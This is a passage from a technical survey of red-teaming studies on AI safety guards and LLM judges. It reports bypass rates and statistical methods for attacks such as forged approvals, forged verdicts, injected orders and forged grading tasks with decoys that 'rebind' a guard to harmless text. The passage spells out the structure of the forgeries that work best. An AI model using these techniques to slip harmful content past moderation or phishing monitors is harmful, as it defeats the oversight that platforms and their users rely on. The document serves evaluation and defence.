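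Some models give different verdicts on the same input. Li and colleagues sent each clean item to every system two more times. They report that the five general language models they prompted as judges changed 4.0 to 8.6% of their verdicts, though their table gives 4.8 to 8.6% for moderation and 1.5 to 5.2% for phishing emails. Jev changed 1.0% on moderation and none on phishing, and Llama Guard 3 8B, tested only on phishing, changed none. If a language-model judge clears 5% of the items it had flagged after a forged note is added, all of that change may come from this variation rather than from the note.

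Setting the temperature to zero, which tells a model to always pick its most likely next token, does not make its verdicts fully repeatable. Weng and colleagues found that judges at this setting still disagreed with themselves on 0.7 to 6.8% of repeated runs. They subtract this noise rate from the raw rate of changed verdicts and call the remainder the excess flip rate. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts under each kind of rewording, but its noise rate was 6.8%, and its excess over harmless rewordings was 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the correction, it would have looked like the least stable of their four main judges.

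Li and colleagues' flip rates are only a rough baseline for a bypass rate because they count any change of action, such as from block to review, in either direction and on harmless items too. The matching baseline is the share of flagged items that the guard clears when the tester reruns the clean input.

This baseline matters more when the test includes only items flagged on a first run. Suppose a guard flags a borderline item on 60% of runs. Once the item is in the test, the next run will clear it 40% of the time even without an attack. Items cleared on the first run are excluded, so the test can't offset these false bypasses with random changes in the other direction.

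Zhou and colleagues deal with this by also looking at all the harmful replies and counting changes in both directions. If the added sentence had no effect, changes from unsafe to safe should be about as common as changes from safe to unsafe. McNemar's test gives the probability of seeing an imbalance at least as large as the observed one by chance. For GPT-4o-mini, placing a short refusal before a harmful reply changed 58 verdicts from unsafe to safe and 2 from safe to unsafe, which is far too large an imbalance to attribute to chance.

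They also measured a "noise floor" for each judge, the share of items on which three clean runs did not all agree. It was 1.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the only reasoning guard in their study, and none of their nine added sentences moved its verdicts by more than 1.2%. DeepSeek's noise floor was 4.8%, higher than any effect they measured on it, so they concluded only that the model is noisy.

These papers define noise differently. If a guard flags an item with probability q on each independent run, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and three runs fail to agree with probability 3q(1 − q). The three-run figure is always 1.5 times as large, so a three-run noise floor of 1.5% corresponds to a pairwise rate of 1.0%.

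Testers should repeat the attacked input as well. The refusal sentence raised the share of items on which three GPT-4o-mini runs disagreed from 0.5% to 10.0%. The bypass rate was 19.9% in single runs and still 18.2% when the majority of three verdicts was used, so most of the effect was systematic.

Run-to-run noise, which a tester wants to remove, can help an attacker who is free to resubmit. If the guard clears an item with probability p on each run, the chance that it passes at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.1, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 65% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak study that compared a single attempt with one method (31% success) to the best of 392 attempts with another (89%). A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A bypass rate should therefore be reported with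 the number of tries.

### Small samples

Even with a perfectly stable guard, a small test leaves a lot of room for error. Kanwat uses Wilson intervals for most single rates. For an observed rate p̂ on n items, the 95% interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When the attack clears every item, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). In an early check on gpt-oss-safeguard, the attack cleared 30 of 30 AdvBench requests, which puts the lower end at 30/33.84, or 89%. If the true rate were 89%, the attack would still clear all 30 about 3% of the time. If an attack clears none of 30 items, the true bypass rate could be as high as 11%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 380 flagged items with no bypasses.

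The choice of interval matters most near 0% and 100%, where guard test results often fall. The bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the observed results and measures how much the rate varies. If every observed item was cleared, every new sample will be too, and the interval shrinks to a point. GuardRebind reports an interval of 100% to 100% for the strongest attack on gpt-oss-safeguard, where a Wilson interval on the 113 flagged items would start at about 97%. Li and colleagues likewise report intervals of 0% to 0% for forgeries that got none of Jev's 79 blocked requests through, but a true rate of 4 or 5% is also compatible with that result.

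*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated yes-or-no data and found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only about 69% of the time with 15 items and 80% with 30. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations.

Running three versions of an attack on each item does not triple the sample, because the versions share an item. Kanwat's bootstrap for the benchmark accounts for this by resampling items first and then the versions within them.

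No interval covers a change in the test itself. Kanwat reports four headline bypass rates for undefended Shieldstral:

| Bypass rate | Flagged items | Score needed to count as flagged | Injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 AdvBench requests | Above 0.9 | A complete forged task with one fixed decoy |
| 70.9% | 300 items from six datasets | 0.5 or more | A similar forged task, with decoys drawn from a pool |
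| 99.2% | The same 300 items | 0.5 or more | The strongest of 52 families |
| 75.0% | 297 test items | 0.5 or more | Families, decoys and questions set aside from training |

The Wilson interval for the 100% figure runs from 95% to 100%, well above 70.9%. Both figures can be right, because the items, the flagging rule and the decoys all differed between the two measurements. Quoting only the 100% figure gives a poor idea of how a similar forgery affects a broader set of items.

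### The strongest attack, chosen afterwards

The 99.2% may be inflated because Kanwat ran 52 attack families and then reported the best one for each guard. This selection favours families that were lucky as well as strong. If all 52 families had a true bypass rate of 80% and each faced a separate set of 30 items, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one family bypassed the guard on 28 or more items, a rate of at least 93%. The effect is smaller but still present when families run on the same items, because their chance variation is partly shared.

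GuardRebind uses hundreds of items for most guards, so luck probably explains little of its figures. The more serious issue is that each figure describes an attacker who already knows which family works best on that guard. Kanwat therefore also reports results for one forgery per guard that was fixed before the test runs, and on Shieldstral it cleared 71.7% of the flagged items. Of the 52 families, 36 cleared more than half of the flagged items on Shieldstral but only 8 did on Qwen3Guard, so an attacker choosing a family at random would have a much harder time with Qwen3Guard.

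A tester who wants to measure the worst case can choose the strongest attack on one set of items and measure it on another. Testing many attacks for significance also requires a correction, because about one in twenty attacks with no effect will pass the usual 5% test by chance. Zhou and colleagues use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for significance as the number of tests grows.

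### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks, even a long one, can miss attacks that someone would find by adapting to the guard's responses. Kanwat trained a version of Shieldstral to resist forged tasks, then tested it with three kinds of attack. Trying 684 prepared attacks on each of 50 flagged items got 4 items (8%) past the guard. A search that used the guard's score to decide what to change next, with at most 300 calls per item, got 47 (94%) past it. The third attack used the model's gradients to optimise a short string of tokens, and it succeeded on all 20 items Kanwat tried it on. The score-guided search also drew on a wider range of harmless prompts as decoys than the fixed list did, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference between those two results.

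The material available to a search limits what it can find. Li and colleagues ran a search that could combine nine phrases, with at most eight queries per request. It got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra. They say the gap could be due to chance, and that the choice of phrases favours Jev because most came from attacks that work on language-model judges.

A search also needs a control that gets the same number of tries. The single piece of filler that Kanwat tested on Shieldstral got no items past the guard. But when the search could choose among up to 300 pieces of harmless text per item, with no forged labels or questions, it got 35 of 50 items past the undefended guard. Against the trained guard, harmless text alone worked on 26 of the 47 items where the full search had succeeded, so the attacker didn't need a forged task for about half of them.

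## Testing notes, orders and forged approvals

Attackers can use safety claims, orders and forged approvals to tell the guard what to conclude. When the wording is fixed, these rarely work on content moderation but work much better on some other tasks. They work better still when the attacker can keep rewriting them.

### Eight systems and one set of attacks

Li and colleagues published the broadest comparison in October 2026. They sent the same injected text to eight systems: Jev, five general language models prompted as judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of the open-weight model GLM), and Meta's classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The study covers four tasks, with 100 cases per condition for most attacks:

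- Input moderation uses harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and harmless requests on similar topics.
- Injection detection asks whether the output of a tool contains an instruction meant to change an AI agent's behaviour.
- Routing asks whether the agent should finish the user's task or take the action the attacker wants.
- Phishing detection asks whether an email from a public corpus is phishing or legitimate.

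TypeSafe AI announced Jev on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). An application sends Jev content, as plain text or a record with named fields, along with the developer's questions. A question can ask for yes or no, one of up to 255 options, or a level on a scale. Jev answers only in probabilities, so an attacker has to shift those probabilities and can't make it print a chosen word.

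For moderation, Li and colleagues used the question set that TypeSafe recommends. It has four yes-or-no questions, about jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and one question about severity. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of "yes" on the first four, the application passes a message only when

max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) < 0.35.

Higher values send the message to review, and values of 0.70 or more on the jailbreak and harmful-request questions block it. A severity of at least 2 out of 3 turns a review into a block. Phishing detection uses one question with two options, and the application flags the email when the probability of phishing is at least 0.5.

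The language-model judges received the same questions in their system prompt and wrote a probability for each answer, so the same thresholds applied. Li and colleagues' success rate measures the same thing as the bypass rate used so far, and a request that only drops from block to review does not count as a success.

### Input moderation

Without an attack, Jev flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests and the language-model judges flagged 79 to 89. The table gives the range of bypass rates for each class of added text.

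| Added text | Jev | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, a note claiming approval, and self-justification | 0–1% | 0–6% |
| A denial that the request involves a particular hazard or any harm | 0–6% | 0–9% |
| A claim that the consequences are trivial | 0% | 0–8% |
| Forged approvals in a structured record | 0% | Up to 9% |
| A forged verdict from an earlier check | 0% | 2–9% |

Ordering the six systems to ignore the question got nothing past any of them. Two of the forgeries raised Jev's jailbreak probability, a fake system message by 0.15 and a duplicated field in the record by 0.10. A denial that closely matched the wording of Jev's harmful-request question cleared 6%, and it was the only text in the table that clearly worked against Jev.

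GPT-6 Astra's 6% result under a claim to be a security researcher could be noise, because the model changed 7.5% of its moderation decisions when Li and colleagues sent it clean inputs again. They describe the effect as small but real because the confidence interval excludes zero, but the 7.5% is a better comparison than zero, even though it is only a rough baseline. The same doubt applies to most of the language-model column. Jev changed only 1% of its decisions on clean inputs, so its 6% is harder to dismiss as noise.

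The sentence about a teaching slide got more than half of GPT-6 Astra's blocked requests through, well above these low rates, mainly because it changed what the message asked for. Li and colleagues tested its two parts separately. On the language-model judges, the claimed teaching purpose alone got 0 to 6% of blocked requests through, about the same as any other claim, while the request for only a general explanation got 32 to 57% through. Adding the purpose to that request roughly halved the effect on three of these judges. Jev passed nothing with either part alone and 9% with both.

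Assuring a judge that a request is legitimate can also make it more likely to flag the request. When Li and colleagues added a statement that harmless requests were legitimate despite their alarming wording, the GLM judges flagged 19 to 31% of them, up from 9 to 12%. The flag rates for Jev and the GPT judges stayed within their normal variation.

Jev pays for its resistance with false alarms. It flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17% for the other judges.

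### Phishing detection

Forgeries that had never worked on Jev before worked on phishing emails. Jev flagged 62 of the 100 phishing emails when there was no attack. An approval record with a forged verdict got 19% of those 62 through, a forged verdict from an upstream moderation service got 24% through, and both together got 29% through. Jev's verdicts on clean emails never varied, so the forgeries caused all of these changes.

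Jev was not the weakest judge in this test. When shown the combined forgery, GPT-6 Astra cleared 33% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 28%, while the three GLM judges each cleared 8 to 11%.

Li and colleagues also varied the forged fields to see which kinds mattered. The email counts below follow from their percentages.

| Forged addition to the email | Bypass rate on Jev | Emails cleared, of 62 |
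|---|---|---|
| Approval record and upstream verdict combined | 29% | 18 |
| Verdict from an upstream moderation service | 24% | 15 |
| Approval record with a verdict | 19% | 12 |
| One verdict field named to resemble Jev's own output | 18% | 11 |
| Threat rating | 13% | 8 |
| Result of a spam check | 10% | 6 |
| Administrator's approval, or a fake system message | 3–5% | 2–3 |

They conclude that a forged field works when it states a verdict on the content and fails when it only claims authority. The top and bottom of the table support this, but the middle is less clear because a difference of six emails to three could easily be chance. The fake system message is also an awkward example of only claiming authority because, as Li and colleagues describe it, it declares the content safe, which is a verdict. The form may matter as much as the claim, and a short field in a record may work better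 than a sentence in a message.

The position of the field also affected the results. With a forged verdict nested one to three levels deep in the record, Jev cleared only 3 to 5% of emails. On GPT-6 Astra, deeper nesting raised the rate from 14 to 20%.

Jev received the forged fields as real fields beside the email. This setup assumes that the application lets outsiders add fields to the record, which a sender who controls only the body of an email normally can't do. However, the language-model judges received the same record as text, and the GPT judges still cleared about three emails in ten.

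### Does a clear rule protect a judge?

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of task. In moderation, a judge checks whether a text matches a listed hazard. Phishing has no single decisive cue, so a judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and might treat a forged verdict as more evidence.

The gap between zero of 79 and 12 to 18 of 62 is too large to be chance, but the explanation for it is much less certain. Li and colleagues tested the forgeries only on moderation and phishing, one task of each type, and they acknowledge that the phishing result comes from a single English corpus. The two tasks also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

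One is the decision rule. If a forged verdict halves a probability from 0.9 to 0.45, the phishing task clears the email, but the moderation task still sends the request to review, which counts as a failed attack. The attacker also has to get all four moderation probabilities below 0.35, and one of them covers attempts to override instructions. The forgeries that raised Jev's jailbreak probability therefore made their own success harder. The phishing task has no such question, so a suspicious-looking record can affect only the phishing verdict.

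Another possibility is that Jev was less sure about the phishing emails. The other judges' results point this way. The combined forgery cleared 28 to 33% on the three systems that caught 61 to 64% of phishing without an attack, and 8 to 11% on the GLM judges, which caught 77 to 81%. They all had the same task, so the clarity of the rule can't explain that gap. But six systems, three of them versions of one model, are too few to establish the pattern.

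Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found something similar when they rebuilt 510 agent cases as choices for Jev. Each case offered a small set of actions, one of which the attacker wanted, and the attacker could write only part of a tool's output. Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of cases. In an exploratory analysis, they found that a later search succeeded mostly where Jev had only slightly preferred the safe action at first, or where the attacker wrote most of the tool's output. In the 468 cases where neither was true, the attack succeeded once.

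Li and colleagues measured how far flagged moderation requests lay from the block threshold and found only 5 of 79 within 0.2 of it. If many of the 62 phishing emails lay close to their own threshold, it was much easier to change their verdicts with forgeries.

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of the rule's effect by giving GPT-4o-mini two grading prompts for the same replies. The short refusal cleared 19.9% of flagged replies under their general prompt, but only 1.7% under a stricter one that told the model to grade only usable harmful content. This supports the idea that a clear rule helps, but the stricter prompt also told the model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, so the benefit may come from that warning. The result also may not apply to forged verdicts, which are a different attack from a short refusal.

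A better experiment would keep the phishing emails and forgeries the same and change only the question. One version would ask for an overall judgement and the other about specific signs, such as a link whose domain doesn't match the sender's. Both versions should use the same threshold and start from emails that the judge flags with similar confidence. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer should test forged verdicts on each task separately and not assume that a good result on moderation will carry over to other tasks.

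### Rewriting the text until it works

Most of the figures so far come from tests with fixed wording. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose injected text and revise it based on Jev's answers. Their benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, ranging from customer support to moderation. They attacked only questions that Jev already answered correctly, and used other language models to remove edits that changed the right answer.

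After this search, an order to ignore the task and return a chosen answer reversed 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions. Notices impersonating an administrator reversed 86.1%, and a third party's stated wish or belief reversed 57.5%. Repeating the clean question gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

These success rates are much higher than the 0 to 1% that Li and colleagues measured for orders on moderation, even though both teams tested the same release of Jev. The search explains a good part of the difference. In a sample of 465 attacks of all types in the benchmark, the first proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time and the full search 43.2%. For injected commands, the first proposal alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, still far above Li and colleagues' result.

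The rest probably comes from how Hu and colleagues define success. They count any correct decision that becomes wrong, so a harmless support ticket sent to the wrong department counts as much as a harmful request that passes. Each of their requests also contains only one question, usually with no second answer that could catch the attack. The 92% therefore shows that Jev is not generally immune to orders, but it is not an estimate of how many harmful posts an order would get past a moderation system.

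A clear question may not be enough protection either. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can create per day, and the correct category is obviously account limits. With a direct order added, Jev chose account balances instead, with a confidence of 1.00.

Wu and Lim also ran a search, using Jev's probabilities as feedback, but their success rate rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%. Their program chose among a small set of prepared wordings, while Hu and colleagues' language model could write new ones. Adding a standard prompt injection phrase, which told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, made Wu and Lim's attack less effective. Jev chose the attacker's action in 51 of 2,550 calls with the plain malicious request, and in none after they added the phrase.

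A test built only from familiar override phrases may make a judge look safer than it is. Li and colleagues' search, which combined ready-made phrases, got 6 or 7 of 50 phishing emails past Jev and 13 to 20 past GPT-6 Astra. A search that could write its own text might get more emails past both.

### Models built as guards

Kanwat tested similar text on the five purpose-built guards in GuardRebind. The injected text contained only instructions, either as a bare sentence, as a note or as a forged instruction field. The strongest version for each guard cleared these shares of flagged items:

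| Guard | Strongest instruction-only text |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6.2% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 7.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 20.2% |

Kanwat had predicted at most 10% on every guard, but ShieldGemma's figure was 20.2%, with an interval from 14.3 to 26.8%. ShieldGemma flags so few items to begin with that this amounts to only about 34 requests.

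On some guards, instructions worked little or no better than irrelevant text. Harmless text added after the request got 4.3% of requests past Shieldstral, close to the 7.0% for instructions. On Llama Guard 3 1B, harmless text got 41.2% through, and instructions did far worse.

Forged verdicts worked somewhat better than orders on Shieldstral. Kanwat tried four kinds on 200 flagged items: a written assessment, a structured moderation record, a note from a safety team and a supposed earlier output of the guard. The guard cleared 6 to 19% of the items. A complete forged grading task reached 96% on the same guard, but a platform that receives thousands of scam posts would still notice the lower rates. Shieldstral gives its verdict without written reasoning, so this range may not apply to a reasoning guard.

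A false claim about purpose can also get harmful content past a model built for moderation. Zhou and colleagues placed a sentence before harmful chatbot replies that described them as material for a university cybersecurity course. Llama Guard 4 then cleared 34 of the 277 replies it had correctly flagged, or 12.3%. It cleared 11.9% in all three repeated runs, so the effect wasn't random variation. The effect was strongest for privacy and disinformation, where the guard cleared about a third of the replies in each category. It was absent for malware and hacking, the one category where a cybersecurity course would make sense. That suggests the guard wasn't checking whether the claimed purpose fitted the content.

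The effect of such a claim also depends on what a model was trained to detect. In Li and colleagues' study, calling the input a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged, but made Prompt Guard 2 flag more injections.

### Guards that reason before answering

There is much less evidence on guards that write out their reasoning, and most of it concerns gpt-oss-safeguard. In Kanwat's early check on 30 harmful requests, the guard marked none as safe when the injected text simply claimed the content was safe, but marked six as safe (20%, interval 10 to 37%) when the text ordered it to return the safe verdict.

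The 20% is higher than the 6.2% for the strongest instruction-only text in the main benchmark, which used 113 flagged items from a wider range of sources. The orders also differed in that the early check's order named the exact output the policy asked for, while the benchmark's orders told the guard to disregard the request. Naming the output may have made the order more effective. If so, an attacker who knows the developer's answer format has an advantage.

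More reassuringly, the same model's results barely changed under any of Zhou and colleagues' added sentences, including the claim about a university course. GPT-4o-mini had been vulnerable to the short refusal under the same general prompt, so the difference in this comparison came from the model, not the wording of the policy. However, none of the added sentences included an order to return a particular verdict, and their wording was not adapted to the guard.

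*WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a reasoning guard that looks for prompt injection in web pages read by an AI agent. Its developers added an order aimed at the guard to the start or end of malicious pages. Detection improved in some cases, and they take this as a sign that the guard treated the order as evidence of an attack. An injection detector should respond this way, because its policy forbids orders to AI systems. A spam or self-harm policy has no such rule, so a guard applying one may have no reason to count the order against the content.

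One comparison suggests that reasoning can make a model more vulnerable to injected text. Hu and colleagues tested the text they had developed against Jev on two versions of StartLux, an open model that also returns typed decisions. The version with reasoning, which had additional reinforcement learning, followed injected commands 7.5 percentage points more often than the version without it. Administrator notices reversed 80.9% of the reasoning version's correct decisions and 70.2% of the other version's. In a separate pair of models, reinforcement learning without added reasoning made no difference, so reasoning is the more likely cause. However, the StartLux result comes from a single pair whose versions differ in both reasoning and reinforcement learning.

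None of these studies reports how often a forged moderation record or earlier verdict gets content past gpt-oss-safeguard. The 0 of 30 result for a bare safety claim is a poor estimate of that rate, because on Jev's phishing task a claim of approval got almost no flagged emails cleared, while a forged verdict got up to a quarter of them cleared.

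## Testing forged policy text and substitute grading tasks

A forged grading task gives the guard a different text to judge, whereas a forged verdict tries to influence how the guard judges the original text. Suppose a marketplace uses a guard to catch scams, and the guard flags a seller's post. The seller adds a second task below the offer, made to look as if the marketplace wrote it. This task repeats the question about scams, followed by a harmless sentence about delivery times. If the guard answers the second question, it correctly answers "no" for that sentence. The application treats the answer as a verdict on the whole post and publishes the scam.

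Kanwat hypothesizes that this kind of target rebinding happens because a guard grades the last complete grading task in its input. A task consists of the fields the developer normally fills in and a text or conversation to judge. How much an attacker must forge to make a task look complete depends on the guard's format. Kanwat says the results fit this hypothesis but do not establish it as the cause.

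Earlier prompt injection researchers also faked the end of one task and the start of another, but they wanted to make a general language model do a different job, whereas a rebound guard keeps doing its usual one.

### Building the forgery piece by piece

The best evidence comes from Shieldstral, which gives its verdict without written reasoning. A grading task in its format consists of an instruction, a safety question and a document. Kanwat took 100 AdvBench requests not used in any exploratory run and kept the 75 that Shieldstral scored above 0.9. Each row of the table covers a different piece of text added after those requests.

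| Text added after the request | Share cleared | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An order to disregard the text above, alone or as a note | 0% | 0–5% |
| Neutral filler of similar length | 0% | 0–5% |
| A forged instruction containing the same order | 0% | 0–5% |
| The forged instruction and a forged question | 0% | 0–5% |
| A forged document containing a harmless decoy | 9% | 5–18% |
| A forged question and the decoy | 100% | 95–100% |
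| The forged instruction, the question and the decoy | 92% | 84–96% |

The question and the decoy had little effect separately, but using both got every request past the guard. The median score fell from 0.986 to 0.016, and the highest score under attack was 0.469, below the flagging threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would still let 84% of the requests through.

If the guard were obeying the attacker, an order to disregard the request should have worked at least some of the time. The complete forgery got all 75 requests through without the order, but only 69 with it. The order couldn't have increased that number, but it could have left it unchanged. If the order had no effect, six changed results would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03), so this is modest evidence that the order made the forgery less effective.

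The low bypass rate for a decoy without a question depends on the test items. On GuardRebind's broader set, which uses a looser rule for what counts as flagged, Shieldstral cleared 25 to 37% of its flagged items when given only a forged document. Adding the matching question roughly doubled the bypass rate, to 70 to 72%.

The guard cleared all 75 requests when Kanwat put the same question and decoy after the request, but only 15% when Kanwat put them before it. This fits a guard that usually grades the last task. It doesn't always do so, or it would have cleared none of the requests that came last. The guard also cleared none when the content ended with harmless filler instead of the question and decoy.

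### Changing only the decoy

The decoy test keeps the forgery the same and changes how harmful the substitute text is. In a first comparison on 39 requests, the guard cleared all of them with a harmless decoy, 33% with a borderline decoy, and none with a decoy that it flagged when shown alone.

Kanwat then ran a larger version with 150 flagged requests and 40 decoys. Shieldstral first scored each decoy alone, with scores from 0.00 to 1.00. Decoys that scored below 0.1 cleared 98% of the requests, and those that scored above 0.9 cleared 0%.

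Spearman's rank correlation summarises the relationship. It ranks the decoys by their own score, ranks them again by bypass rate, and measures how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = cov(R_s, R_b) / (σ(R_s) · σ(R_b)),

where R_s and R_b are the two sets of ranks and σ is the standard deviation. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in a decoy's harm lowered the bypass rate. Kanwat found −0.84.

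Most of the uncertainty in that number comes from the choice of decoys. Resampling the requests gives an interval from −0.85 to −0.82, but resampling the decoys gives −0.93 to −0.67. Kanwat had predicted a correlation of −0.8 or stronger and a bypass rate that never rose from one range of decoy scores to the next. The correlation was that strong on the test items but was −0.78 on the development items, and the bypass rate rose in places. Kanwat therefore counts the prediction as only partly supported.

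Decoys with middling scores gave the least consistent results. The borderline decoy from the first comparison scored only 0.03 alone, yet the median score of the attacked content was 0.71, so the guard was evidently still processing the original request. This decoy cleared a third, whereas decoys scoring below 0.1 in the larger test cleared 98% on average. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a decoy's effect depends on more than its own score, perhaps also on how closely its subject resembles the request.

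### Misdirection or persuasion

A persuaded guard accepts that the harmful request is safe, or obeys an order to call it safe, so its verdict should depend little on how harmful some other sentence further down is. A misdirected guard judges that other sentence by its normal standard, so its verdict should depend on how harmful that sentence is, as Shieldstral's mostly does.

The harmful decoys alone would be weak evidence, because content that combines a harmful request with a harmful decoy is harmful throughout, and a guard that read all of it correctly would also flag it. A guard that averaged harm across the whole text could also produce the pattern, since a harmless decoy would lower the average and a harmful one would not.

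The piece-by-piece test makes averaging an unlikely explanation. The forged question contains no reassurance and adds little harmless material, but it raised the bypass rate from 9% to 100%. Removing the labels while keeping the words reduced the rate to zero. Averaging doesn't explain why the decoy depends on the labels and the question.

Shieldstral has a separate weakness to harmless text, which let the search without forged labels clear 35 of 50 items. The first text tried on each item, chosen before the guard had returned any score, cleared 28% of the items. In all 35 successes, at least some of the added text came before the request. Harmless text placed only after the request cleared 4.3% in the main benchmark. This weakness therefore explains little of the success of forged tasks at the end of the content, though it would complicate a test that put forged tasks at the start.

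### What the attacker needs to know

Keeping the policy secret gives Shieldstral little protection. In an exploratory test, the attack still cleared 100% of requests when the forged question only paraphrased the developer's question or asked about a related safety topic. It cleared 89% with a generic safety question and 9% with an unrelated one. An attacker who did not know the real question but included several guesses also cleared every request.

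Rewording the policy didn't help either. Kanwat tried eight versions, each with a matching forged question, and the bypass rate ranged from 87 to 100%, with a median of 99%. This contradicted Kanwat's prediction that the result would vary widely with the policy. When Kanwat switched among three policies on the broader benchmark, ShieldGemma's bypass rate changed by up to 13.7 points, while the rates for Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral and Llama Guard 3 changed by up to 6.8.

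A forged task seems to work only if it contains a question that the guard treats as part of its job. An attacker can write such a question without seeing the policy, because anyone can guess that a safety guard answers questions about safety.

### Results on five guards

For each guard in GuardRebind, at least one attack family gets more than 93% of the flagged items past it. The table also gives each guard's bypass rate for a forgery of its own format, which Kanwat fixed before the test runs, and for the strongest of four forgeries with a harmful decoy.

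| Guard | Strongest family | Forgery of its own format | Strongest with a harmful decoy | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 99.2% | 71.7% | 13.6% | Rebinding |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 100% | 71.7% | 9.4% | Rebinding |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0% | Rebinding to a forgery of the whole task |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 100% | 100% | 11.1% | Rebinding and sensitivity to trailing text |
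| ShieldGemma 2B | 100% | 73.6% | 84.3% | Mostly general evasion |

gpt-oss-safeguard is the only reasoning guard in the table, and its policy sits behind a role boundary. Generic forgeries with ordinary question and document labels cleared only 2 to 13% of its flagged items. A forgery that imitated the guard's message format and contained no instruction cleared 71.7% (interval 65.2 to 78.5%). The model's familiarity with its format seems to have helped the attacker, even though the forged markers were plain text.

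The family that cleared 100% is less informative about the cause because it included an order to disregard the earlier text, so its success could come from rebinding, obedience or both. Kanwat's early check on 30 AdvBench requests separates the two better. Forged structure with a harmless decoy and no order cleared 93%, while the same structure with a harmful decoy cleared none. An order to give the safe verdict cleared 20% alone, so this guard is somewhat susceptible to orders too, but obedience can't explain the 93% result because that attack contained no order.

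When a post contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned several verdicts. Kanwat counted the post as flagged if any of them reported a violation, which gave bypass rates of 2.9 to 3.5% for two of these attack families. An application that read only the last verdict would have let 87.3 to 90.6% through, so the outcome for these two families depends more on the code that reads the reply than on the model. Kanwat chose the stricter rule after seeing the replies, but that rule also gives the lowest bypass rates.

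Kanwat used only this guard's verdicts. A follow-up could also check whether its written reasoning describes the harmful request, the decoy or both.

**Qwen3Guard** was the hardest guard to rebind. Generic labels got at most 18.3% of its flagged items cleared. In a small probe of 40 training-split items, forging only a new conversation got five cleared, while forging the whole task, including its policy and category list, got all 40 cleared. With a harmful decoy, the same long forgery left the median score at 0.997. This is good evidence that what counts as a complete task varies from guard to guard, so a low bypass rate from generic forgeries could mean that the tester hadn't forged enough of the format.

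**Llama Guard 3** was much easier to fool. A single forged question and decoy made it clear 84 to 100% of the items it had flagged, in every label style and language Kanwat tried. A forged document without a question made it clear 53 to 69%. Part of the effect is sensitivity to whatever text comes last, since adding harmless text at the end was enough to clear 41.2%. Rebinding probably contributes too, because forging a task raised that rate by up to 59 percentage points, while harmful decoys lowered it to 11.1% or less.

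The Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard templates limit the judgement to the last user turn. If forged text looks like a new turn, a guard that grades it is following its instructions about which turn to judge. Kanwat reasonably describes this as a gap in the task specification as much as a parsing failure. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact generative guard for prompt injection and jailbreaks that also grades only one turn, by design the last eligible one. Its evaluation uses one target turn per example and does not test how a longer conversation affects the verdict, so it can't show whether a forged extra turn would become the target.

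Kanwat also tried a forgery on Llama Guard 4, outside the main benchmark. The forgery got all 29 flagged requests marked safe, while a plain claim of safety worked on none of them. But Kanwat reached the model through an outside provider, and the forged markers may have broken the provider's chat template. The result shows that the deployed service failed, but not that the model graded a decoy.

ShieldGemma fits the hypothesis worst, since whether the decoy was harmful made almost no difference (83.3% cleared with a harmless decoy, 84.3% with a harmful one). It also responded more to plain orders than the other guards did, and adding harmless filler before the request raised the success rate of the own-format forgery from 73.6% to 100%. Kanwat calls this closer to generic evasion. That label is fair, but it doesn't explain how the added material reduces the guard's sensitivity to harm anywhere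 in the text.

Because of these differences, a developer should interpret a high bypass rate differently for each model. A high rate on Shieldstral suggests that the model fails to keep track of which text to judge, but fixing that failure in ShieldGemma might leave most of its bypasses in place.

### Looking for the mechanism inside Shieldstral

The tests so far measure how changes to the input affect the verdict. Kanwat also tried activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which of them determine the output. If copying the values at one position flips the verdict, that position carries information the verdict depends on.

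The experiment used 100 pairs of inputs. One input in each pair had the harmful request first and the decoy in the forged document, and the other swapped them. Kanwat copied the residual stream (the vector at each position that successive layers update) from the run on one input to the run on the other.

Patching the final position at any layer from 20 to 25, the last of 26 layers numbered from zero, flipped the verdict on at least 99% of inputs. This is close to guaranteed because Shieldstral's output is computed from that position, which already contains the verdict by the late layers.

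Patching the forged labels, with or without the forged question between them, moved the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by at most 5% of the gap between the two runs and flipped at most 3% of verdicts. The effect might have been larger if the model used these labels to decide which text to grade.

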